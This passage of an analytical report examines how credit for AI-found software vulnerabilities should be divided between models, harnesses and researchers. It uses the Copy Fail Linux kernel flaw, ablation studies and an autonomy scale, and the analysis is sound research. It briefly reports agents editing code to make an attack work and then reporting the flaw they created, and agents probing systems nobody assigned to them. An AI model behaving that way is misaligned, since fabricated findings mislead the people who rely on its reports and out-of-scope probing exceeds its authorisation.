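Antiy argues that AI cannot make such a connection spontaneously, but offers no test of this.

In some respects, Lee gave the tool less help than Heelan and Fort gave their models. Heelan told o3 which type of flaw to look for, and Fort gave small models the flawed function itself. But Lee's sentence was more specific to the target than Heelan's prompt, because it directed the tool to one unusual route for data.

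### Three sets of changes that were harmless alone

When the kernel decrypts data, it uses one list of memory areas for the input and another for the output. Copy Fail resulted from changes that developers made in 2011, 2015 and 2017.

In 2011, kernel developers added authencesn, an encryption method for secure network connections. It used the output buffer as temporary storage while rearranging some numbers. Only the kernel's own networking code called it, and that code never read the temporary data.

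In 2015 developers extended AF_ALG to this family of methods. Ordinary programs could now use authencesn, and splice() could put pages of cached files on the input list. The same year, developers converted authencesn to a newer internal interface, which made it write one of its scratch notes just past the end of the proper output. This was still harmless, because the cached files were in the input and the notes went into the output.

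In 2017, a developer made AF_ALG use a single combined list for input and output. For decryption, the new code copied most of the input into the output area. It attached the last piece, a tag for detecting tampering, to the end of the output without copying it. If the tag came from a cached file, the file's page was now directly after the output, where authencesn wrote its scratch data.

In *crypto*, the note explaining the 2017 change, the developer assumed that an operation of this kind "will not write the tag buffer". Im confirms that this is true of the other standard methods in the family; only authencesn broke the rule, which nobody had written down.

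Xint Code did not need this history, because all three pieces were present in the code it scanned. But it had to connect two facts from different files: pages from the input could end up in the output, and one method wrote beyond its proper limits. Lee had studied the interface and had his suspicion before the scan, but nothing in Im's account suggests that he had already made this connection. The tool therefore did much more than confirm something he knew.

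### One flaw, several credits

The banner on the flaw's website, Xint Code's *Copy Fail*, reads "found by Xint Code". Theori's answer on the same site is the more modest "AI-assisted". Below that, Theori advertises audits of other companies' software done "the same way", with "one operator prompt, no harnessing".

The first two descriptions are compatible. Xint Code probably found Copy Fail if finding a flaw means being the first to identify all of it, but the tool assisted Lee if the discovery began when he became suspicious of AF_ALG and splice(). However, the banner doesn't mention Lee, and it is easier to repeat than the other description.

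The advertisement is more misleading. "No harnessing" presumably means that customers don't have to build anything, such as fuzzing harnesses, before a scan. This may be true, but Xint Code contains a harness in the sense used here, and Theori's engineers had to build it. Any customer could write the first two sentences of the "one operator prompt" in a minute, but the third drew on months or years of expertise in attacking the kernel. Copy Fail is therefore poor evidence of what the product would find for a customer who has no one like Lee.

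Theori claims "Zero human intervention" elsewhere on the page for the tool's wins against three database programs at the ZeroDay Cloud contest, but not for Copy Fail. Im describes the division of work more accurately: "a researcher identifies the attack surface, XC analyzes it".

The kernel note accompanying the fix (Xu, 2026, *crypto*) has the line "Reported-by: Taeyang Lee" and does not mention AI. Biggers also names Lee and adds a link to the website. A "Reported-by" line records who sent the report, not how that person found the flaw. A count of AI discoveries based on searching these notes would miss one of the best-known examples.

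The press divided the credit differently. The headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel* credits an "AI-Equipped Security Researcher", which presents Lee as the discoverer and the AI as his tool. LWN's *A security bug in AEAD sockets* (2026), a brief notice on a Linux news site, credits the firm Xint with disclosing the flaw and leaves AI out.

Sam James, a Gentoo Linux developer, raised the question of credit while asking what Theori had sent to the kernel's security team. In *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, James (2026) wrote that the company's promotion implied the tool had done "most of the work". He said he did not know whether it had.

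In Theori's account, Im does not state how many findings the scan produced, how many were false, or who checked them. A crash checker would have helped little because, as Antiy points out, the faulty write looks legitimate to the kernel. Theori sent the kernel team a working attack with its report, which proved that the flaw was real, but Im doesn't say whether Lee, his colleagues or the tool wrote the attack. As with XBOW, the credit due to the people who checked the findings depends on how many they had to throw out. They may have had little sorting to do, since the tool ranked Copy Fail at the top.

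### The missing run without the hint

Theori could measure how much Lee's observation mattered by running Xint Code many times on the unpatched crypto subsystem, with and without the third sentence of the prompt, and counting how often it found Copy Fail. Similar success rates would mean that the hint contributed little, while success only with the hint would mean that it was essential. A formal division of credit would also need an estimate of what Lee could have found without the tool, which he can no longer test because he knows the answer.

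Theori has not published such a comparison, and apparently nobody else has either.

The original scan also found other serious flaws, including a second one that lets a user gain extra privileges. If those flaws have nothing to do with splice(), Xint Code could find serious problems in this code without a relevant hint. But Theori was still keeping their details private when it announced Copy Fail.

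The closest published test still included the researcher's hint. In *DeepSeek + Claude Code Reproduce CVE-2026-31431 Linux 'Copy Fail' Privilege Escalation*, the blogger Black & White Path gave the same subsystem to DeepSeek v4 Pro, a Chinese model. The prompt was almost identical to Theori's but added twelve general rules for auditing code.

DeepSeek correctly reported that all writes went to the output, but it did not check what the output contained. When asked to look again without any direction, it still missed the flaw. At Claude's suggestion, the blogger then asked whether the output always consisted of fresh memory, and DeepSeek found the attached pages from the input. It found the faulty write after one more prompt, about a file it had claimed to have checked but had not.

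Claude already had the answer from studying Theori's account with the blogger, so DeepSeek did not rediscover the flaw independently. DeepSeek's early failure is more informative. The blogger reports that five other models given the same prompt got stuck on the same unchecked assumption. Lee's hint was evidently not enough for any of them, just as Heelan's was not enough for Sonnet 3.5. This supports giving Xint Code real credit for the step from input to output, although the test can't show whether its model or its harness made the difference. The evidence is thin because the blogger describes only one conversation with DeepSeek and doesn't report repeated attempts with the other models.

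If a model found the flaw without the hint now, the result would be hard to interpret. The fix has been public since the beginning of April, Theori explained the flaw in detail on April 29, and many others have written about it since. A newer model may have been trained on some of this material, and an agent with internet access could look it up. A model might go straight to authencesn because it reproduced the answer from its training data, and its report would look much like a discovery.

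Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, measured a related effect. They took publicly known flaws in open-source software and removed names, version numbers and other clues that identified the program. On 20 of these flaws, the success rate of AI agents nearly doubled when the clues were restored, from 21.25 percent of attempts to 40.83 percent. Some of the increase may come from knowing how a program normally works rather than from remembering the flaw. These flaws were mistakes in permissions and workflows, not in kernel memory, but the kernel would be much harder to disguise, since its function names and structure are familiar to any model trained on public code.

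VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, says a widely discussed AI-assisted find often leads to a stream of very similar ones, as researchers apply their own AI models to the original. These later finds can be new flaws, but the researchers started with a much better hint than Lee had.

A failed rerun is easier to interpret than a successful one, because a model that misses the flaw has not benefited from any memory of it. But the model has to fail repeatedly. *HoF-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can rediscover flaws that AI systems had found, reports that repeated scanning was the most consistent way to find more of them. The test gives models the vulnerable files, but a rerun of Copy Fail should not, because connecting the right files was much of the work of finding the flaw. The cleanest rerun would use a model trained before April 2026, without internet access. Theori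 is in the best position to run it if it still has the March version of its tool.

More recent systems may not need a hint like Lee's. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model found and exploited 948 Linux flaws that give an ordinary user full control, for about $1.2 million. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* (2026), the scan covered 5,034 suspect areas of code totaling about 2.8 million lines, or 7 percent of the kernel. People could hardly have supplied an expert observation for each area. It is therefore plausible that a system from late 2026 would have found Copy Fail unaided, but Xint Code used models from eight months earlier.

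## Experiments that change the model or the software around it

The DeepSeek test of Copy Fail could not show whether Xint Code succeeded because of its model or its harness. To separate the two, researchers can change one and keep the other fixed.

If only the harness changes, any difference in results beyond luck shows how much the harness adds for that model. A better model might not need the same help. A harness may also contain a fuzzer or a pattern search that finds flaws by itself, so measuring what the model contributed inside the harness also requires running the harness without the model.

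If only the model changes and the harness stays the same, the experiment shows how much a better model improves that setup, but not what either model could do without it. Builders may also have adjusted the harness to suit one of the models. And if the harness discards a file before any model reads it, the flaws in that file will look too hard for all of them. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) presents one file that six harnesses dropped before their models saw its code, five of them without any notice.

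Suppose the photo library contains ten flaws. A weak model finds one of them alone and six with a harness, while a strong model finds six alone and eight with the harness. The harness helps the weak model find five more flaws and the strong model two more, so its contribution depends on the model. Only an experiment that tests both models with and without the harness would show this.

### A very small model and nine planted flaws

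Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, kept the model the same and removed parts of the harness. The team, mostly from the Norwegian research institute Simula, used a model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. They wrote a C program of about 550 lines and planted nine flaws in it, each of a different type. They also added safe uses of risky functions as decoys.

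In the full pipeline, several copies of the model examined the source code in different roles. The pipeline used text patterns to find risky code and a table to match each pattern to a type of flaw. A fuzzer then ran the program under AddressSanitizer, starting from inputs the researchers wrote by hand, and the model suggested variations. With seven copies of the model, the pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

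The researchers then switched off the handwritten inputs, the text patterns and the table. The model had to write its own inputs, and none of them triggered a planted flaw. Some contained placeholder text, or the name of a constant instead of its value. The model also cited six lines of source code as suspicious. Two of them contained planted flaws, and the model named the right type for one. The score fell from 9 of 9 to 0 of 9 when measured by crashes, and to 2 of 9 when measured by cited lines.

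The breakdown of the full pipeline explains the drop:

| Planted flaw | What found it |
|---|---|
| Stack overflow, command injection | Text patterns and the fuzzer |
| Heap overflow, format string, use-after-free, double free, null pointer | The fuzzer |
| Integer overflow | A search for risky arithmetic |
| Password written into the code | A search of the source code, and the model |

A conventional search also found the one bug credited to the model. Someone who saw only the 9 of 9 result might have concluded that a tiny model was excellent at finding bugs.

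Riegler and colleagues acknowledge that they developed five versions of the pipeline against these same nine flaws. To catch the integer overflow, for example, they added a search for that kind of arithmetic. One early version scored 100 percent only because it read the flaws' names in the program's comments. Much of this work was per-target setup, although it looks like general setup, because the patterns and starting inputs came to contain part of the answer.

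They argue that the gap between the two scores holds despite this objection, because tuning the harness does not improve the unaided model. This supports the low score, but tuning raised the high score and so widened the gap, and the pipeline might find far fewer flaws in an unfamiliar program. The low score is also uncertain, because the number of planted flaws the model cited varied between zero and four from run to run.

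They don't report running the full pipeline without the model. The breakdown suggests that the pipeline would still have found most of the flaws, although the model had also supplied some of the fuzzer's inputs.

Riegler and colleagues conclude only that a single score for a model and its harness doesn't measure the model, and that anyone who acts on such a score should know which part produced it. Their experiment supports this despite the tuning. They explicitly avoid claiming that harnesses matter more than models, because they didn't test a larger model.

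### A harness that a model improved

In *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) describe AgentFlow, which automatically searches for better harnesses. As motivation, they point out that success rates with one fixed model range from 20 to 80 percent depending on the harness.

That fourfold range comes from TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long command-line tasks for agents. It tests general computer work, although Wizwand's *Vulnerability Discovery on TerminalBench 2 snapshot 2026-04-17* mislabels the scores as vulnerability discovery. The range also depends on including weak harnesses. The top ten entries in Wizwand's list, all using Claude Opus models, scored between 65.6 and 84.3 percent. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that, on a similar test, switching between three open-source harnesses changed a model's success rate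 by no more than 8 percentage points, though the amount of text processed per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A poor harness can evidently ruin a good model's score, but the choice among competent ones may mostly affect the cost of running the model.

AgentFlow represents a harness as a diagram of agents, with their instructions, tools and connections. A language model proposes a change to the diagram. AgentFlow runs the new harness and collects evidence such as error messages, crashes and a record of which code ran. The model uses this evidence to work out which part of the harness failed, and proposes another change.

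With Claude Opus 4.6, this process raised the TerminalBench-2 score from 35.2 to 84.3 percent. The *Daily Scholar Papers Report* (2026), a digest of the paper, also reports that AgentFlow reached only 51.8 percent when it could not change the prompts, 71.9 percent when it could not change the tools, and 76.4 percent when it could not change how the agents were arranged. Prompts therefore mattered most here. But *Agentic Harness Engineering*, which describes another automated search on the same benchmark, reports that improved tools and memory each helped, while the improved prompt alone made results worse.

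Liu and colleagues ran AgentFlow on Google's Chrome browser with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and scored each harness by the number of distinct crashes it produced. The search used 192 graphics processors for seven days, according to Riegler and colleagues. It found ten zero-days, two of them critical, and Google confirmed all ten. It isn't possible to tell from the count alone how many of the ten Kimi K2.5 would have found in an ordinary harness.

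In AgentFlow, Kimi K2.5 searched for flaws, diagnosed the harness's failures and proposed changes to the harness, so the harness's contribution should not all be counted as human. If researchers restored the original harness and found only two of the ten flaws, they would credit the other eight to the improved harness, even though Kimi K2.5 had designed many of the improvements. People had written the search procedure and the scoring rule, chosen Chrome and supplied the processors.

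In the Simula experiment, people had built the removed parts by hand, so the harness's contribution was much closer to being their own. A language model wrote most of FuzzingBrain's code under human direction, so credit for that harness is shared between the model and the people who directed it. An ablation of the harness doesn't measure some human work, such as choosing a promising target or checking the reports afterwards.

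### One workflow with several models

Niels Provos, a security researcher who in 1998 added the OpenBSD code containing the 27-year-old flaw, kept his harness and changed the model. In a post republished by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, he argues that the ability to find such flaws comes from the harness as well as from restricted models like Mythos Preview.

Provos's workflow has a coordinating agent that reads a journal of what the other agents have tried and decides which one to send next. It never reads the target's source code. Because the journal is stored on disk, each agent can start afresh without losing earlier work. Provos first used Claude models, then redirected the requests to GLM 5.1, an open-weight Chinese model, and left the rest of the workflow unchanged. GLM 5.1 found a flaw that had been in a widely used library for 18 years and confirmed it with a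 crash checker.

So the workflow doesn't depend on one company's models. But GLM 5.1 and Claude searched different software, so this was not a comparison of the models. GLM 5.1 used about 27 million tokens per run and Claude used roughly 10 million. Provos attributes the difference to GLM 5.1 needing more rounds to reach the same conclusion. A smaller Qwen model could not run the workflow. Provos accepts that the quality of the model "sets the floor" for what a harness can get out of it. He reports no runs in which the same models searched without the workflow, so the results can't show how much the workflow added.

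Humans also contributed more than Provos's argument suggests. In the OpenBSD test, he pointed the workflow at code he knew contained the flaw, and he had to steer Opus 4.6 by hand to confirm it. He writes that later investigations ran without such steering, but confirming a new flaw in a media program under realistic conditions still took "some human guidance", and he led the assessment of how serious GLM 5.1's discovery was.

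Hou, Wang and colleagues make a stronger claim in the full title of *Revelio*, that the harness is as important as the model. In their harness, a cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first reads every file and lists possible flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then writes inputs to trigger the most plausible ones, and a crash checker confirms which are real. They ran it on nine OSS-Fuzz projects, each of which took about an hour and cost $18 to $46.

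The post refers to 19 "potential security risks" and later calls them vulnerabilities, but manual validation confirmed only 14 security issues, so 14 is the safer figure. That is still a good result for about $300, especially because the researchers picked the projects at random from heavily fuzzed ones, which leaves little room for choosing easy targets.

The result does not support the title, however. Hou, Wang and colleagues report only one harness and one pair of models, so the experiment does not show whether the harness or the models matter more. Sonnet 4.6 is also a capable model, and it had already produced many crashes in Anthropic's much simpler OSS-Fuzz test. Revelio shows that a cheap model can do the first reading when a better model and a crash checker follow it.

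### Cloudflare's and Mozilla's harnesses

Companies that search their own code have more experience running strong models at scale, but they rarely keep one factor fixed. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes how the company started with a general-purpose agent that followed about 450 lines of written instructions in a single session. One run found only about half the bugs that repeated runs found together, and mostly the simpler ones. After about an hour, the agent also began to forget its earlier findings.

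Over about six weeks, Cloudflare turned these instructions into a system that could scan 128 code repositories. Different agents map the code, search for one type of attack each, try to disprove the findings and revisit neglected areas, while a database stores their results. The company kept the original security advice almost unchanged, so much of the added engineering provided memory, repetition and a division of labour rather than new expertise about flaws. The largest improvement in quality came from a sandbox, an isolated environment where agents could compile and crash programs.

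Cloudflare found that different models caught different shares of the bugs in the same target, and it now uses one model to search and another to judge the results. It calls the harness "the bit that lasts". Outlasting the models is a reason to invest in a harness, but it doesn't show how much the harness contributes.

Cloudflare's engineers connected Semgrep's code-scanning tool to the harness, but the searching agents did not use it once in a month. The agents wrote 25,472 times to a "wishlist" for requesting things they lacked, such as a virtual machine or a configuration file. When a person supplies the missing item, the system can repeat the task. A simple comparison of harnesses would miss this human help because it arrives between attempts. The help usually contains little information about where a flaw is.

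Mozilla's engineers built their harness on the company's existing fuzzing infrastructure, which predated the language models, and made the model easy to replace. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, switching to Mythos Preview improved several steps at once, because it was better at spotting possible bugs, writing tests for them and explaining their effects. Yet Opus 4.6 had already found an "impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities in Mozilla's small early experiments.

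Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, offered "a cheap 50/50" as the split between harness and model, as quoted in jc-aiwiki's *mozilla firefox mythos security harness*. This is a rough estimate, as "cheap" suggests. Mozilla could produce a better one by running Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in both its early and later harnesses, on the same version of Firefox. Even then, the estimate might not be a single percentage, for the reason the photo-library example shows.

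### Four models in eight versions of a harness

In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) changed both the model and the software around it. They used DeepSec, an open-source harness that picks out suspicious files, has an agent investigate them, and then has the same model recheck the findings. Their target was a real program that had about 150 such files and whose flaws were not public at the time.

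They first ran 24 models in this harness, twice each. The average number of confirmed security flaws per run ranged from 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 121 for GLM-5.3. The models also complemented each other, since GLM-5.3's two runs found only 160 of the 265 distinct flaws found across all runs. However, the models worked through different agent programs, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, so the software around them was not entirely the same.

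Galea Curmi and Wilde then tried eight versions of the investigation step with four of the models. The three most informative versions were a minimal prompt, an engineered prompt with advice on types of flaw and false positives, and the engineered prompt plus a map of how the program's functions connect. The table gives the average number of confirmed security flaws per run.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt and map |
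|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

The main result compares the first column with the last, weighting each flaw by severity. By that measure, the richer version improved results by 86 percent for the small Gemma model, 36 and 20 percent for the two middle models, and 2 percent for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four. This is the best published evidence that a harness's value depends on the model inside it.

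The engineered prompt alone (middle column) helped all four models, but adding the map to it helped only Gemma. GLM-5.1 did far worse with the map than without it. GLM-5.1 also gained more from the engineered prompt than Gemma did, so the weakest model does not always benefit most. Part of GLM-5.1's gain may come from doing more work, because its runs with the engineered prompt cost about five times as much as those with the minimal one.

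The exact figures are also uncertain because each version had only two runs, and Galea Curmi and Wilde report that a model's total with the minimal prompt could shift by a third between them. A similar map made with a different tool gave GPT-5.5 its best result, 91 flaws. The researchers had rightly chosen their main test in advance, and it used the other map, but the 2 percent figure does not establish a general limit on how much a harness can help a strong model.

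Another test compared the engineered prompt with and without the map on 21 known flaws in C and C++ programs. The models received the vulnerable file each time. Each of the four models found one or two more flaws with the map. These gains are too small to show whether weaker models benefited more.

### Whether stronger models need less harness

Stronger models seem to need less help with where to look and what to look for. GPT-5.5 with the minimal prompt found over three times as many flaws as Gemma did in its best version of the harness. GPT-5.5's gain was small even though it had many flaws left to find. It reported about 80 in a run, while the 24 models together found 265. The map apparently gave the model little that it could not work out for itself. Mythos Preview's results with a one-paragraph prompt fit the same pattern.

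A strong model can sometimes make up for a missing part of the harness too. Bajaj and colleagues once told an agent to examine a closed-source Apple driver with a particular analysis program, but forgot to start the program. The agent switched to a simpler tool and still found problems.

All of these models, however, worked within a harness. In the study by Galea Curmi and Wilde, even with the minimal prompt, software selected the files and later filtered the findings. Semgrep's test showed that selection alone can greatly affect even a strong model's results, although in Vidoc's experiment the model did some of the selection itself.

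Checking reported flaws is harder to leave to the model. Cloudflare reports that agents sometimes edited a program's source code to make an attack work, then reported the flaw they had just created. Its harness now tests every proof against the original code. For GPT-5.5, the map did not increase the number of flaws found, but the share of false reports fell from 10 percent with the minimal prompt to 5.3 percent with the map. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026), a study of commercial programs without source code, reports that general-purpose agents came close to specialised ones at finding flaws but struggled to prove them. They became competitive at proving flaws too once the researchers gave them purpose-built tools for examining and debugging the programs.

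If this pattern continues, people who build harnesses will spend less of their effort on hints about flaws and more on supplying machines, tools and reliable checks. That work can still determine whether a search succeeds, but it reveals much less of the answer than a sentence like Lee's.

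## The cases on one autonomy scale, and how credit is recorded

People did some of the work in every search described so far, but what they did varied. Heelan selected the code for o3, Theori passed on a researcher's observation, and XBOW's staff read its reports before sending them. Lbath and colleagues compare such arrangements by what remained for a human to do. They took the idea from the levels of driving automation, which the Society of Automotive Engineers defines by the part of the driving left to the human.

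### Six levels and three further grades

| Level | What the AI system does | In the photo library |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing | A researcher reads the caption code alone |
| A1 | Advises a person, who performs every action | The researcher asks a model what could go wrong with caption lengths |
| A2 | Carries out specific steps that a person sets | A model writes a fuzzing harness for the caption function |
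| A3 | Plans and runs the whole task, but a person prepares each target or steps in when the system gets stuck | An agent searches files that somebody picked out for it |
| A4 | Completes the task on a given target without human intervention | Somebody names the library, and the agent returns a report |
| A5 | Chooses its own targets and works across many of them for long periods | The agent picks the library itself |

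In July 2026, agents under evaluation found flaws in systems that nobody had assigned to them.

Lbath and colleagues rate four tasks separately: discovering a vulnerability, validating it, writing a patch and validating the patch. The first two matter most for the credit for a discovery. Each result also receives three grades:

- Correctness is the share of delivered results that hold up. At C0 most of them are wrong, and the autonomy level doesn't count. At C1 most are right. C2 means that they hold up as often as an expert's, or about nine times in ten if nobody has published a rate for experts. C3 is the same accuracy on code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years.
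- Access runs from T1, for systems that only their developer can use, through selected partners (T2) and anyone who signs up (T3), to open-weight models (T4).
- Evidence is E1 if it comes only from the system's developer, E2 if it includes details that others can check, and E3 if an independent party confirmed the result.

A system at A4·C2 works unattended and is about as accurate as an expert. The correctness grade does not count the flaws a system misses, because nobody knows how many flaws real software contains.

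### From prescribed steps to unattended discovery

Lbath and colleagues had AI agents collect more than 50,000 sources and work out when systems first reached each level. Two of the authors then reviewed the results. These are the main dates for discovery:

| Date | Level | What reached it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | A2·C1 | Models that wrote fuzzing harnesses in pipelines designed by people |
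| October 2024 | A3·C1 | The first agents that planned a whole search and found zero-days |
| May 2025 | A3·C2 | RepoAudit, a code-auditing agent; maintainers confirmed or fixed 94% of its reported bugs |
| June 2025 | A4·C1 | XBOW |
| August 2025 | A4·C2 | A system for Android apps that confirmed 97% of the zero-days it reported |
| April 2026 | A4·C1, open-weight | Kimi K2.5 in the AgentFlow harness |
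| May 2026 | A4·C3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| October 2026 | A4·C2, open-weight | DeepSeek V4 Pro in the harness that Galea Curmi and Wilde tested; 94.5% of its reports were true |

Open-weight models took about 10 months to match the first unattended discoveries and about 14 to match the first at expert accuracy. Lbath and colleagues consider these delays upper limits, because they are based on the first documented use of a model on real software, and someone may have used one earlier without publishing. They also date each result by the first source that gives both its autonomy and its accuracy, so Mythos Preview appears under May, although it was announced in April with its first discoveries.

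### The cases compared

The next table gives the answers to the five questions for each case. Lbath and colleagues rated XBOW and Mythos Preview. The levels marked "unrated" are for cases missing from their list of discovery ratings. Those levels are this report's own, based on their definitions, and another reader could reasonably move some of them by one level.

| Case | Who chose the target? | Who narrowed the code? | What did the prompt give away? | Who built the harness? | Who filtered the results? | Level |
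|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and ksmbd | Heelan | Heelan | The type of flaw and how ksmbd works | Heelan (a simple script) | Heelan | A2 or A3, but C0 (unrated) |
| XBOW on HackerOne | Staff and a scoring system | XBOW | A web address, sometimes a login | XBOW's engineers | Automatic checks, then staff | A4·C1 |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Organisers | Organisers in 32 of 48 challenges, then the systems | In some challenges, a suspicious location | The teams, using the organisers' fuzzing harnesses | The systems | A4, mostly on planted flaws (unrated) |
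| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | The model | Almost nothing, as far as Anthropic has published | Anthropic | A crash checker, a second agent, then people | A4·C3 |
| Small models, one function | Fort | Fort | Where the data and its length came from | None | Fort | A2, not discovery (unrated) |
| Nano-analyzer on FreeBSD | AISLE | Almost nobody | A focus on memory errors | AISLE | The model, then coding assistants and staff | A4 if accurate enough (unrated) |
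| Copy Fail | Theori | Theori, to one subsystem | Lee's observation | Theori | Not published | A3 if accurate enough (unrated) |

In Heelan's case, o3 gets no level because only about one report in 50 was right, which is below the bar. Even without that bar, the case would be hard to place, because o3 did all the reasoning but none of the planning. Heelan chose what it read, and it answered in one go, which suggests A2. But o3 also turned a large body of code into a report of an unknown flaw, which is all of discovery as Lbath and colleagues define it, so A3 is defensible.

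That result is fair to o3 as a system, because nobody could have relied on its reports, but it describes the discovery poorly, because o3 explained a flaw that Heelan had missed. The scale measures what a system can do repeatedly, so a system can score poorly and still deserve credit for a single find.

Nano-analyzer may have the same problem. Nobody intervened while it scanned the FreeBSD kernel, but Fort has not published how many of its hundreds of findings were real. In clearbluejar's rerun on a smaller part of the kernel, only one of Gemma's 30 findings was real.

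The way the AI Cyber Challenge final was run clearly fits A4. But Lbath and colleagues treat planted flaws as benchmark evidence, which can support a rating but cannot normally determine one. In their ratings, they cite Team Atlanta's report on Atlantis only as one of several sources for unattended patching.

### Is a hint preparation of the target?

Copy Fail is a borderline case between A3 and A4. Nobody is known to have intervened during the hour-long scan, but Theori gave Xint Code a target, the kernel's crypto subsystem. If "prepares each target" means only technical work such as compiling the program, the scan belongs at A4.

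But this can't be exactly what Lbath and colleagues mean. Anthropic's researchers had to get each program running in a container before Mythos Preview could search it, and Mythos Preview still received A4. The model has a separate A3·C3 rating, which rests partly on Mozilla's account of its Firefox search. In that search, people and automated signals determined which files and functions the model would examine. Lbath and colleagues do not explain the difference in detail, but the two ratings make sense if directing the search lowers the autonomy level and getting the program to run does not.

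On that reading, Copy Fail rates A3 because Lee's observation was specific to this code, and someone would need to supply a new one for the next target. A firm rating would also require knowing what share of Xint Code's findings were true, which Theori has not published.

The level applies only to this scan, not to Xint Code in general. Theori reports that the tool beat three database programs in a contest without human intervention, which would be A4 if outsiders confirmed it. The other serious flaws found by the Copy Fail scan might also deserve A4, if Lee's observation didn't help find them.

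### Does an isolated function count as discovery?

Lbath and colleagues define discovery as reporting real vulnerabilities "without being pointed to a candidate", where a candidate is a suspected weakness with a location. Fort gave his eight models a location but did not tell them what was wrong there, so by this definition he supplied only part of a candidate.

A useful test is whether the operator would have handed over the same code if the flaw had been somewhere else. Fort would not have, because he chose the function for its known flaw. Heelan's second selection passes because he included every command handler in ksmbd without knowing about the log-off flaw. Theori's choice of the crypto subsystem also passes, because the company's researchers knew that code well but had not yet found the flaw.

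Fort's experiment is therefore closer to validation, where a system confirms or rejects a candidate that someone else supplies, and doesn't count as discovery. The six models that Fort tested fully on both versions of the FreeBSD function gave the right verdict in 24 of 36 runs, but half of the functions in that test were vulnerable. Most candidates in a real list would be safe, and the models wrongly called safe code vulnerable in 12 of 18 runs, so they would do much worse on such a list.

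The experiment is incomplete even as validation, because Lbath and colleagues require a proof for every real flaw, and models without tools could not run one. It is best described as a single step that a person specified, which is A2.

Some tasks in the AI Cyber Challenge raise the same difficulty. When the organisers warned of a suspicious location, a system that confirmed the flaw was validating a candidate. The systems received only 13 such warnings, so most of their results are unaffected.

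### Weaknesses of the scale

Checking a system's results afterwards does not lower its level, and the correctness grade is meant to show how much checking the system needs. This works for Mythos Preview because the outside firms counted the false reports they removed. It fails when people filter the reports before anyone counts them, as XBOW's staff did, so XBOW's C1 describes the system and the staff together. The ratings have no separate mark for this, although a note in the appendix mentions the review.

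XBOW's rating also depends on whether duplicates count. The rating is based on a figure of 72 percent, which includes them. The stricter figure, which excludes them, is 49 percent, just below the threshold, and would leave XBOW with no level. Someone interested in who discovered what would prefer the stricter count.

Mythos Preview is also a borderline case. Its accuracy of 90.6 percent barely exceeds the expert threshold of about 90 percent, and the figure comes from more than 1,000 projects, some of which may not have had years of expert scrutiny. The E3 grade for independent confirmation is also generous, because Anthropic hired the firms and published the result.

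Lbath and colleagues rate the model and harness as one system. This avoids crediting the model with what the harness does, a mistake Riegler and colleagues warn about, but it can't show how much each contributed. They also rate access for the whole system, so a public model inside a private harness counts as private.

Riegler and colleagues give an example of why the difference matters outside research. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic then disabled both for everyone. Anthropic understood that the government had acted because of a way around the models' safeguards, which was essentially to ask a model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It argued that other public models could find the same flaws without this workaround. Riegler and colleagues conclude that the dispute was about how to measure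 what people had gained, from which component, and compared with what. An autonomy level has no baseline, so it would not have settled the dispute. They propose that whoever builds a harness should have to assess what the whole system can do.

A system gets credit for choosing its target only at A5. Below that level, it gets the same credit whether its operator supplies a kernel of 35,000 files or a recent change of 163 lines. Both count as "a given target", though the change leaves far less code to search. The number of attempts also doesn't affect the level. A model that finds a flaw in its first run and one that needs a thousand runs can both be at A4 if their reports are accurate.

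Finally, raters disagreed about how to apply the definitions. An automated pipeline of Claude models first scored all the evidence. Two authors then scored 16 combinations of task and access, and agreed with the pipeline's autonomy level in only 10. They wrote down their preferences, had the pipeline score everything again, and reviewed each result. In this round, the two authors agreed with each other on 88 percent of the levels both rated.

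The improvement is encouraging, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The first measures agreement between people and software, while the second measures agreement between two people who had already settled their rules. In the second round, those two people were also checking levels that the pipeline had proposed, which makes agreement easier to reach than when scoring from scratch. Claude models did the first scoring of evidence about other Claude models, so the authors' review matters especially for Mythos Preview's rating.

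### Credits in vulnerability records

The public record of a vulnerability contains much less than these ratings. A CVE record can list credits under several roles. lmodel's *Enum*, a reference page for the format, defines a finder as someone who identifies the vulnerability, a reporter as someone who notifies the vendor, and an analyst as someone who checks the flaw's accuracy or severity. Other roles cover coordinating the disclosure and working on the fix, and one is called "tool". Docs.rs' *Enum CreditType* describes nearly the same roles in OSV, a parallel format for open-source flaws, and defines "tool" only as "A tool used in the process".

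These roles don't fit AI discoveries well. o3 identified the log-off flaw in ksmbd, so the definitions allow it to be listed as the finder and Heelan as the analyst, since he recognised that the report was true. Most people would list Heelan as the finder and o3 as a tool, which the definitions also allow. "Tool" could describe both AddressSanitizer, which only confirms a crash, and Mythos Preview, which chose the files, identified a possible flaw and wrote the proof. There is no role for the person who chose the target, narrowed down the code to examine, wrote the prompt or built the harness.

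Many records omit credits altogether. Syed (2026), in *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records*, examined all 4,889 CVE records from a two-week period and found credits in 46.9 percent. The differences between the organisations that issue records were extreme:

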